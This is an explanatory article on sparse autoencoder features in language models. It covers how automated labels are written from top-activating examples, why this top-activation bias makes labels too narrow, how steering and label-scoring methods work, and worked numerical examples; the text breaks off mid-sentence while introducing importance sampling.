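# Top-activation bias in automated feature labels, and what a surprising steering effect shows

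## Sparse autoencoder features, their labels and steering

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a long vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what the activations represent and how the network uses them. One of its standard tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary.

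A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can hold millions of features, too many for people to read through, so researchers have another language model write a short label for each one, usually from the few texts that activate it most strongly. Other people then pick features by their labels and amplify them, expecting more of what the label describes, but sometimes the effect is different. One possible cause is top-activation bias, the error that results from writing or checking a label using only the strongest examples. Judging how much this bias explains requires some knowledge of what a feature is, where its label comes from and what amplifying it does inside the model.

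### Why single neurons are hard to read

Single neurons, each of which is one number in the activation vector, are poor units to label because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic studied a tiny one-layer language model and found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

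The usual explanation is superposition. Text contains far more than 512 things worth tracking, so a layer with 512 neurons can't give each one its own neuron. It can instead give each one its own direction, meaning its own combination of neurons, and fit in many more than 512 directions by letting them overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few directions are in use at once, and most are unused at any given moment, since few tokens are Korean and fewer are part of an HTTP request. As a result, each neuron belongs to many directions and fires for all of them.

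Superposition is a hypothesis about large models, and neurons can also become mixed without it. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has a single on-off neuron and must handle four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but must split its prediction three ways the rest of the time, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always has two candidates left, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even without superposition. Partly for this reason, the Anthropic team gave up its hope of training models whose neurons were readable from the start and turned to taking activations apart after training.

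### How a sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector apart

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Let **x** be the activation vector for one token at one place in the model, a list of D numbers. The SAE has F features, with F much larger than D. Its encoder computes an activation strength for each feature i:

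$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

Here **w**ᵢ is a learned vector of D encoder weights, bᵢ is a learned number (the encoder bias), and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the strengths:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

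The vector **d**ᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, **b**_dec is a learned offset that is the same for every token, and **x̂** is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\, \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \|\mathbf{d}_i\| \,\right]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over tokens. The first term increases with reconstruction error and the second with feature activity, so training favors using few features at a time. λ sets the balance between the two. The penalty includes the length of **d**ᵢ because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match. Templeton and colleagues then rescale so that each direction has length one and the strength accounts for all the size.

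Many newer SAEs replace ReLU with JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) defines the function for Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. Values at or above the threshold pass through unchanged and values below it become zero, so a feature's weakest activations never appear in the data.

A feature thus has two vectors. The encoder weights determine when it fires, and the decoder direction is what it contributes when it does. The loss links them only through reconstruction. It has no term for the text the model then generates or for whether a human could describe the feature.

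The reconstruction is also imperfect. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. An average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The reconstruction error, **x** − **x̂**, also matters for steering.

### One direction, many strengths

A feature's decoder direction is fixed after training, but the feature's activation strength varies from token to token. The spread of those strengths over a large body of text is the feature's activation distribution.

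Most of that distribution is zeros. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEs in which fewer than 60 features are non-zero at a time, and a given feature is active in less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark built around finding inputs that activate chosen features, counts a Gemma Scope feature as frequent if it fires on more than 0.5% of tokens.

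Some features are exceptions and fire often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that a substantial fraction fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found some that fire on more than 90%. One of these has a label about climate change but fires on nearly 97% of tokens, almost none of which can come from text about the climate.

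*ConceptGuard* (2025), a paper on using SAE features to detect jailbreak attempts, describes the features' non-zero activations as highly skewed. Usually, most of these values are weak and a small share are strong, though a few features have distributions with two separate peaks.

A feature's strongest activations can occur on different text from its more numerous weak ones. Templeton and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest activations are essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker activations also include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Bricken and colleagues measured a similar difference in a feature for Arabic script, where 98% of tokens are Arabic when the feature is strongly active, but only 25% are when it is barely active. Arabic makes up just 0.13% of the training text, so 25% is still nearly two hundred times its base rate.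 But the other three quarters of the tokens at that level are not Arabic, and a reader who saw only the strongest activations would not learn this.

### How a feature gets its label

Automated labelling started with neurons. In 2023, researchers used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. Paulo and colleagues, mostly at the research group EleutherAI, built a three-step open-source pipeline that does the same for SAE features.

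The pipeline first collects activations by running the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text, in chunks of 256, and recording where each feature fires and how strongly. The choice of text affects which features can be labeled. In one dictionary of 131,000 features for the model Gemma 2 9B, about 15% of features never fired on this sample, which left nothing to base a label on. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired.

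A language model called the explainer, in this case Llama 3.1 70B, then writes the label. It receives 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each in which the feature fires, with markers around the active tokens and their strengths listed after each excerpt. It is instructed to describe concisely what the excerpts have in common, and it need not mention uninformative ones. For a feature that fires on phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat", the explainer wrote a label about words of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labelling a million features this way at $200.

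The EleutherAI pipeline can give the explainer excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths, but Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, describes top-activating examples as the typical input. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of how such pipeline choices affect scores, generates its labels from each feature's ten highest-activating sentences.

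The last step is to score the label. A language model receives the label and a set of texts, and must use the label alone to predict which texts the feature fires on. The label gets a high score if the predictions are accurate. Different versions of this test can give the same label different scores.

Most people find feature labels through a directory. Neuronpedia, the main public one, offers search over 50 million features and other directions. Each feature's page shows its top activations and how often it fires, and lets users steer with it. Someone looking for a coffee feature types "coffee" and picks from the results. As Ronge and colleagues point out, the standard procedure writes these labels entirely from the text that makes a feature fire, so they don't take into account what the feature does to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues tried describing features by their effect on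 output, but most labels in use were not made that way.

### Two ways to steer

Steering means changing a model's output by changing its activations along a feature's decoder direction while it runs. The simple way is to add the direction:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

The number α is the steering strength, and a negative α suppresses the feature. Later layers then use **x′** in place of the original vector.

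The other way is clamping, which fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value c whatever the text. Templeton and colleagues split the activation vector into the SAE's reconstruction and its error, replace fᵢ(**x**) with c in the reconstruction, leave every other feature alone, and add the error back unchanged. They do this at every token. Everything except the clamped feature cancels, and what remains is

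$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \left(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\right)\mathbf{d}_i$$

So clamping is also addition, but the amount added depends on the token. It is c where the feature is inactive and zero where the feature already fires at strength c.

Keeping the error term ensures that the steered and unsteered vectors differ only along **d**ᵢ. Without it, the model would continue from the SAE's imperfect copy of its activations, and a change in the output might come from whatever the copy had lost rather than from the steering.

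When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum observed activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. They usually needed values outside a feature's natural range for interesting results, but at around a hundred times the maximum, the output tended to become nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. This matters when comparing a label with a steering effect, because the label comes from text on which the feature fired naturally, while steering often uses strengths that no text in the dataset produced.

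Steering strengths in different papers are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. Templeton and colleagues give steering strength as a multiple of the feature's maximum activation. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp features to raw values between 100 and 575. Ronge and colleagues multiply the feature's vector by a coefficient, mostly between 1 and 20, so a coefficient of 2 does not mean twice the feature's maximum activation.

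### When the label and the effect disagree

Ronge and colleagues reproduced many of Anthropic's results in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. When they amplified a feature labelled as mentions of coffee, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Steering with other features worked less well. Given the opening "My favorite sport is", the unsteered model wrote about baseball. With a feature labelled "mentions of tennis and related terms" at a coefficient of 1, it wrote about soccer and then basketball, and tennis appeared only at a coefficient of 2. Asked for an example of a bird, the unsteered model gave a hummingbird. With a feature labelled as pigeons and airborne topics, it gave the American Robin at coefficients of 2, 5 and 10 and did not mention pigeons.

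These are single completions from features that the researchers picked out, so they do not show how common such a label-effect mismatch is. They do show that it happens with ordinary labels and public tools, but not why. The pigeon feature may push the model towards several unrelated things at once, and so lack what later sections call causal purity. Or it may have a single effect, such as raising the odds of common birds in general, and the explainer may have been given many pigeon examples by chance. Ronge and colleagues raise both possibilities for a different feature, with a label about exposure to hazards, that also fires on exposure in photography. They also suggest that the steering itself may have failed, and do not choose between the three explanations.

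Someone amplifies a feature labelled "X", and the model does something other than X. Is the feature mixed, or is the label wrong?

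## How labels come to describe only the strongest activations

A label can be wrong even for an ordinary feature. Often it fits the few texts that activate the feature most strongly but poorly describes the other texts that activate it.

Top-activation bias is the error that comes from writing or scoring a label using only a feature's top-activating examples. The error is zero if those examples are representative of everything that activates the feature, and it grows as they become less representative.

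To put a number on it, let f(t) be the feature's strength on token t, and let m(t) be 1 if the label fits that token in its context and 0 if it doesn't. The share of the feature's activity that the label covers is

$$C = \frac{\sum_t w(f(t))\, m(t)}{\sum_t w(f(t))}$$

Both sums run over the tokens on which the feature fires, and the function w sets how much an activation of a given strength counts. The bias is measured by subtracting C from the share of the top examples that the label covers. Neither this measure nor the top examples can reveal the opposite mistake, a label so broad that it also fits text on which the feature doesn't fire.

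The bias can enter when a model writes the label and again when a model scores it. An explainer model that receives only top examples cannot describe what appears only in weaker ones, and the omission goes unpenalised if the test also uses only top examples.

Writing a label from top examples is fairly harmless by itself, and so is testing it only on top examples. If the label comes from top examples but the test covers every activation strength, the label gets a low score and someone can fix it. If only the test is narrow, the label may still be good, though its score doesn't reflect how well it describes weaker activations. When both steps use top examples, a narrow label gets a high score, and people trust it because of the score. Testing on fresh examples doesn't help much if they also come from the top. If the explainer received the examples ranked 1 to 20 and the test uses those ranked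 21 to 40, both sets cover the same small part of the distribution.

### A worked example

Suppose a feature fires on 10,000 tokens. It fires at strength 8 on 500 of them, all about topic A, and at strength 1 on the other 9,500. Of those 9,500, 3,800 (40%) are about A and 5,700 (60%) are about an unrelated topic B. The top 20 examples all have strength 8, so they are all about A, and the explainer labels the feature "A".

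| Weighting | Activity about A | All activity | Share the label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| By count | 500 + 3,800 = 4,300 | 10,000 | 43% |
| By strength | 4,000 + 3,800 = 7,800 | 13,500 | 58% |
| By squared strength | 32,000 + 3,800 = 35,800 | 41,500 | 86% |

The feature and the label are the same in every row. The label is wrong for most activations when they all count equally, but it looks fairly accurate when they are weighted by squared strength. So a statement such as "this label covers most of the feature" means little unless we know how the activations were weighted.

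The right weighting depends on what the label is for. Someone who treats any activation of the feature as a sign of A should count activations, because they will be wrong 57% of the time. Weighting by strength measures the total distance the feature moves the model's activation vector, since each decoder direction has length one. Weighting by squared strength is closer to how SAE training measures reconstruction error.

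Correlation, a common way to score labels, also gives more weight to strong activations. Suppose a scorer predicted the exact activation strength on every A token and zero everywhere else. If the feature is inactive on nearly all text, the correlation between predicted and true strengths over the whole dataset would be about 0.93 (the square root of 0.86), even though the scorer missed more than half of the activations.

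None of these weightings measures how the activations affect the model's output. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, by Oikarinen and Weng, found that in vision models, a neuron's highest activation range accounts for only a very small percentage of its causal effect. It also found that the inputs that produce lower activations are often very different from those that produce the highest, and can't be reliably predicted from them. If SAE features behave the same way, the reassuring 86% is the wrong number to look at. But SAE features may behave differently, because SAE training pushes them to fire rarely and ordinary training doesn't do this to neurons.

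### Why OpenAI used top examples

Labelling from top examples is older than SAE features. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote each label from the excerpts on which the neuron fired most strongly. Another instance of GPT-4, the simulator, used the label alone to predict the neuron's activation on every token of some text. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

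Accounts differ on the numbers. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) gives 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens, with the top five going to GPT-4. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, gives 50,000 excerpts and the top 20. In both accounts, each label is based on at most one in 2,500 excerpts.

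The OpenAI team chose highly activating examples because, according to Atkinson and Feucht, it found that they led to better labels than random ones. This is plausible because most neurons fire rarely, so a random excerpt usually shows no activation. Another option is to sample from all the excerpts on which the neuron fires, at any strength. EleutherAI later tried this with SAE features and found that labels based only on top examples were narrower and missed behaviour at lower activations.

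The team reported scores on a mix of top-activating and random texts, a method now called top-and-random scoring. This was partly to keep the sample small, since a purely random sample has to be large to contain enough activations to judge a label by. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, describe top-and-random sampling as a way to use fewer samples. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the team also wanted to know how well its method would work if polysemanticity were already solved, because a polysemantic neuron may have no simple label.

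This second reason matters for SAE features. Top examples often show only one of the things a unit responds to, so a score based on them doesn't fully test whether the unit is mixed. That was reasonable in a study of neurons already known to be mixed, but it makes the same score weak evidence that an SAE feature has a single meaning.

OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8. It took such a score to mean that, according to GPT-4, the label accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". OpenAI also warned that even high-scoring labels could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. The paper's list of contributions credits Leo Gao with first noticing that the labels were overly broad.

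The method was then applied to SAE features with few changes. Neuronpedia labels SAE features with *oai_token-act-pair*, OpenAI's procedure adapted to newer models. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) has GPT-4o write each label from eight top-activating contexts, then tests the label on four top-activating contexts and four random ones.

Human studies have often been narrower still, showing people only the top examples and asking whether the label fits. Cost is a large part of the problem. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated that having three people check every image in a dataset against one label for one neuron would cost about $600. Better sampling and better ways of combining the ratings reduced the cost of their whole study from $108,000 to $720, so cost is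 now less of an obstacle.

### What a high score can hide

Adding random texts to the test doesn't solve the problem for a feature that rarely fires, because most of those texts don't activate it. The test then covers the strongest activations and the zeros, with very little in between.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows how a wrong label can get a perfect score. OpenAI scored each label on ten texts, five top-activating and five random. Imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about every "2001", but the score can drop only if "2001" appears in one of the five random texts. If n% of texts contain "2001", the chance is roughly 5n%, which is small for any rare word.

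The same arithmetic applies to labels that are too narrow. Suppose the invented feature's 10,000 activations come from 10 million tokens, cut into 156,250 excerpts of 64 tokens, with at most one activation in each. About 3.6% of excerpts then contain a B activation. The chance that five random excerpts include none is 0.964 to the fifth power, or about 83%, so roughly five tests in six contain no evidence against the label "A". Even when one B excerpt is included, it barely lowers the score. A simulator that predicts every A token exactly but misses one B token at strength 1, alongside five A tokens at strength 8, still gets a correlation of about 0.998.

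Huang and colleagues audited 300 neurons drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit each label, and searched a large corpus for other text on which the neuron fired. The neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fit their labels (the labels' precision), but only 50% of the strings that made them fire fit the labels (recall). One neuron with a label about days of the week also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

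These were among the best labels OpenAI had, so half is a poor result. But some of the gap comes from how activations are weighted. The audit counts any activation above zero as firing, as in the count row of the table, while the original score was a correlation and gave more weight to strong activations. The audit's results also had almost no correlation with OpenAI's scores (-0.1), but this is less bad than it sounds, because every neuron in the sample had scored between 0.8 and 1, which left little variation to correlate with.

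*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tested the scoring methods. For units with a known correct concept, Oikarinen and colleagues attached the concept to extra random inputs and checked whether the score fell. It fell for 99.9% of units with ordinary correlation, but for only 60% with top-and-random sampling. When they instead removed half of the correct inputs from the concept, the score fell for 99.4% of units with correlation and 88% with top-and-random sampling.

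Top-and-random scoring fails most clearly on labels that are too broad. The 88% looks better, but the removal was random and took away strong examples along with weak ones. A label written from top examples loses only weak ones, which is much harder to detect with this kind of scoring.

### The BERT illusion

Two years before the OpenAI paper, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google found a problem with top examples. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), they looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an earlier Google language model that turns sentences into vectors.

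In a set of questions from Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron were questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World". In a set of Wikipedia sentences, the same neuron's top examples described events with exact dates, including an air battle in 1940 and plans for a football stadium. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Someone who used only one of these datasets would have had a clear label and no reason to doubt it.

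The team checked whether neuron 221 was unusual. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

The researchers also tested randomly chosen directions, which had no reason to mean anything. Both annotators found patterns in 82% of the top sets for those too. So, at least in BERT, a clear theme in the top examples is hardly any evidence that a direction represents that theme.

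Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. First, each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction come from a different region for each dataset. Second, BERT puts similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the extreme edge of a dataset tend to share a topic. Third, annotators sometimes find patterns that aren't there.

The illusion involves changing the dataset, while top-activation bias involves changing the activation strength, but the two overlap. When the team compared the top ten activations from pairs of datasets, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other 62%, every top example from one dataset was weaker than every top example from the other. Pooling two such datasets would therefore push the weaker dataset's pattern out of the top ten, and a label-writer who looked only at the top examples would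 miss it.

SAE features differ from BERT neurons, and SAE training is meant to find directions that are more meaningful than random ones. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, still cites the illusion as a reason not to rely on top examples alone.

### A feature labelled "Redbubble"

Similar things happen with SAE features. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a feature's maximum activations commonly have a clear focus while its lower ones are noisier. One feature in the paper fires most strongly on text about the Space Shuttle. It fires more weakly on "shuttle" in a sentence unrelated to space and on "enterprise" referring to an aircraft carrier, though a reader can at least guess how these are connected.

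The connection is harder to guess in an example from a 2026 forum post, *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*. Its author took 40 random features from an SAE for Google's Gemma 3 27B and had a language model label each one from its top five examples. One label was about the word "Redbubble", or common function words in instructions for using Redbubble, a website that prints designs to order. The feature's top three examples are about making money on Redbubble, but the fourth looks like a honey shop's FAQ page, the seventh is a software release note, and the eighth is an encyclopedia-style article about Veerappan, an Indian bandit.

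The label was wrong by the fourth example, which was one of the five the labelling model received. Three vivid examples seem to have outweighed the rest, and giving the model more examples may not fix this.

The author tested the labels on the examples ranked 6 to 15, which are still near the top, and the average score was close to chance. Testing on such strong examples would hide top-activation bias, so if that were the only problem, the labels should have scored well. These features' activations may drop off so quickly that the sixth example is already a weak one. The scoring may also have been faulty, as the author suspects.

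A second label, built from another model's descriptions of Gemma's activations, was about e-commerce listings and selling guides. It fits the honey shop but not the release note or the bandit. The feature may respond to several unrelated things, or to a pattern of grammar or layout that these texts share and neither label mentions.

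## Scoring a label across the full range of activations

Ten texts that strongly activate the feature can't show whether the Redbubble label was too narrow or simply wrong. A better test, called full-distribution scoring, would also use texts on which the feature fires weakly or not at all. It needs far more texts per label than the ten OpenAI used, so each test must take little compute.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

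The three most common tests differ in what the scorer, the language model that checks a label against texts, has to answer.

OpenAI used simulation to test neuron labels, scoring each label by the correlation between predicted and true activation strengths. The correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated. Simulation is slow because the scorer must predict a strength for every token.

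In detection, the scorer judges only whole texts. In Paulo and colleagues' version, it sees five texts at a time, in shuffled order and with nothing marked. It answers 1 for each text where it expects the feature to fire and 0 for the others. If the label is about positions in American football, a text about the tight end Rob Gronkowski should get a 1 and a text about month names in *The Lord of the Rings* should get a 0. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing scores about 0.5 when the feature doesn't fire on half the texts.

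Fuzzing works like detection, except that each text has some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the feature fires on those tokens. EleutherAI's first version, from July 2024, split a feature's activations by strength into ten equal groups (deciles) and took seven texts from each. Five of the seven had the tokens where the feature fires marked, and the other two had random other tokens marked.

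Detection tests whether a label picks out the right kind of text, and fuzzing tests whether it picks out the right words, so a gap between the two scores helps show where a label fails. One feature in Gemma 2 9B, with a label about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scores 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The scorer can easily recognise a linking verb when "is" has been marked, but many English texts contain linking verbs, and the scorer can't tell from the label which of those texts activate the feature. Another feature, with a label about web addresses that contain query parameters, scores 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scorer can distinguish links from other text but can't predict which parts of a link activate the feature.

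The main advantage of detection and fuzzing is that they are cheaper than simulation. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer and 100 texts per feature, Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features would cost $588 with detection, $676 with fuzzing and between $3,600 and $18,700 with simulation. The cheaper tests don't seem much worse. When people rated how well 81 labels fit their texts, the rank correlation between their ratings and the automated scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

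Yes-or-no answers ignore the strength of each activation. Paulo and colleagues argue that this loses little information, because an SAE feature is zero almost everywhere and most of the variation is in whether it fires at all. But detection and fuzzing therefore count a weak activation as much as a strong one.

EleutherAI found that its fuzzing scorers judged correctly marked texts well but missed almost all the wrongly marked ones. A scorer that accepted every marking would be right on 50 of the 70 texts and so score 71%, unless the test gives the two kinds of text equal weight.

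### Too broad and too narrow

EleutherAI uses a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" to illustrate the two ways a label can fail. The label "the word stop" is too broad because it also fits many texts where the feature doesn't fire, while "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses every "won't stop".

Precision and recall measure these two errors. Let L be the set of texts that fit the label and F the set of texts on which the feature fires:

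$$\text{precision} = \frac{|L \cap F|}{|L|} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|L \cap F|}{|F|}$$

The broad label has high recall and low precision, and the narrow one has the reverse. Recall is the share of activations that a label covers, counting each activation equally, so top-activation bias normally appears as low recall.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the three pets. The label "dog" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67, while "animal" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Only "pet" scores 1 on both. A study in which people judge whether a label fits a neuron's top images measures only recall, so "animal" would look perfect.

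*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for feature labels, swaps the meanings of precision and recall because it treats the feature as a detector for whatever the label describes. Its precision is the share of activating texts that fit the label, which is recall in the formula above. Low precision in *FADE* therefore suggests that the label is too narrow or the feature is mixed, whereas low precision in the formula above suggests that the label is too broad.

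### Top, random and evenly spread examples

Paulo and colleagues used these tests to measure how much the choice of examples matters. They took more than 500 features from the 131,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 9B and had Llama 3.1 70B label each feature three ways: from its top examples, from random activating examples, and from examples spread evenly over the activation range. They tested every label on 100 texts that activate the feature, ten from each activation decile, and 100 texts that don't.

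They also used a third test, embedding scoring. A small model turns the label and each text into vectors and ranks the texts by their similarity to the label. The score is the chance that a random activating text ranks above a random silent one. The medians were:

| Examples behind the label | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
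| Evenly spread | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (a random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Labels written from top examples scored a little lower on fuzzing than labels written from evenly spread examples. The middle half of the top-example labels scored between 0.64 and 0.83, and the middle half of the others between 0.69 and 0.87. Showing the explainer 10 examples instead of 40 lowered the fuzzing score by about as much as switching to top examples did, and using a much smaller explainer lowered it more. On embedding scores, the top-example labels did better, perhaps because a short label on a clear topic resembles the texts it describes more closely than a long, hedged one does.

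But two larger effects partly cancel in the medians. With a top-example label, the scorer is better at ruling out texts that don't activate the feature but worse at recognising texts that do. Accuracy falls in the lower activation deciles for all three kinds of label, but fastest for labels written from top examples.

Half the texts are silent, so a detection score is the average of recall and the share of silent texts that the scorer correctly rules out. If the scorer makes no mistakes on silent texts, a detection score of 0.72 means a recall of 0.44. The label for the invented feature with 10,000 activations, which covered 43% of them by count, would also score about 0.72. A label can therefore score well above chance and still miss more than half of what activates the feature.

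The test also favors broad sampling somewhat, because it gives every decile equal weight, as the evenly spread sample does. EleutherAI, which had earlier found the same pattern in GPT-2, said that matching the examples used to write labels to those used to test them should raise scores. Equal weighting is fair if weak activations matter as much as strong ones, but if they matter less, the advantage of broad sampling shrinks and could reverse.

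### "Buffy" and the leftovers

Two features show why the average gain is modest. The first fires most strongly on the word "buffer". The explainer's label from the top examples described buffers as things that separate, shield or protect, whether physical barriers, chemicals or computer memory. Its label from examples across the whole range also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television series. The broader label scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrower one.

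Assuming the scorer made no mistakes on texts where the feature was inactive, recall rose from 0.48 to 0.86. This is a clear example of top-activation bias. The feature seems to respond to a string of letters, but its strongest examples also share a meaning, so the explainer described the meaning. Studying those examples more carefully couldn't have corrected the label, because "Buffy" wasn't among them.

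The result is reversed for the second feature. Given the top examples, the explainer wrote a label about food and events involving food, often with leftovers. Given examples from the whole range, it wrote a label about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which could describe almost any English text. The food label scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection, while the other scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely better than a random label.

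To get a detection score of 0.89, the food label must have matched at least 78 of the 100 activating texts, and therefore at least 28 of the 50 from the weaker half. So food was a reasonable description of most weak activations too. There was little bias to remove, and the wider sample only made a real pattern harder for the explainer to find.

Broader sampling therefore doesn't always improve a label. It helps when weak activations contain something that strong ones don't, but makes the label worse when they contain the same thing less clearly. Since no one knows in advance which kind of feature they have, a sensible response is to write one label from the top activations and another from the broader sample, then keep the one that scores better across all deciles. This approach relies heavily on the score.

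### When the silent texts are too easy

These scores can fail to show that a label is too broad, as OpenAI's test did with "year 2000 and 2001". Suppose a feature fires on one text in 1,000, and its label fits all of those texts plus an equal number of others. The feature doesn't fire on half the texts that fit the label. But a random sample of 100 texts on which the feature doesn't fire contains, on average, only 0.1 texts that fit the label, so the expected detection score falls only from 1 to 0.9995.

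Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random texts on which a feature doesn't fire can't show whether it fires on a word everywhere or only in certain contexts. Sampling from every decile of activation reveals labels that are too narrow, but not those that are too broad.

The metric checks in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* found the same weakness more generally. Oikarinen and colleagues took units with a known correct concept, randomly added or removed concept labels, and recorded whether the score fell, as it should. They did this for 18 metrics. A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of units, on real units and on idealised ones. Five clearly passed:

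- correlation over all inputs
- cosine similarity, which resembles correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first
- the F1 score, which combines precision and recall
- intersection over union, the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either
- the area under the precision-recall curve

Balanced accuracy failed this check. It averages the success rates on active and silent inputs, as detection does in the Paulo experiment. When the researchers added wrong labels, it fell for only 54% of real units. The metrics that failed mostly worked for units that fired on more than 10% of inputs, but not for units that fired rarely. Most SAE features fire on far fewer than 10% of inputs.

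Passing both checks is only a minimum requirement, so the team also tested whether each metric ranks correct labels above wrong ones, using units whose function is known, such as a classifier's output neurons. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0, correlation over all inputs averaged 0.88. With top-and-random sampling, it averaged 0.66, no better than the 0.67 for recall alone.

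Choosing harder silent texts makes detection stricter. EleutherAI proposed taking them from the texts that activate features with similar decoder directions, since such features tend to fire on similar text. A label about "stop" would then need to be specific enough to distinguish "don't stop" from "bus stop". Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels failed such tests.

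### Correlation over all inputs, at a price people can pay

Correlation passes the checks because it penalises both errors. For a neuron in a vision model, let aᵢ be its activation on image i, and let cᵢ be 1 if the label fits the image and 0 if it doesn't. With N images, the correlation is the average of one term per image:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i, \qquad h_i = \frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

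Here μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of a and c over all images. A label gets a lower correlation if it misses moderately activating images or fits many images that don't activate the neuron. Checking the label against only the top images would detect neither problem.

The activations are easy to compute, but someone has to judge cᵢ for every image. Judging only a random sample doesn't solve this, because the sample can miss a rare concept. If the concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images, a random sample of 90 contains none of them about 91% of the time. The correlation is then undefined, because cᵢ is the same for every sampled image.

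In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues solved this with importance sampling. They deliberately show people the informative images more often, then correct for having done so. If qᵢ is the probability of drawing image i, and S is the sample, the estimate is

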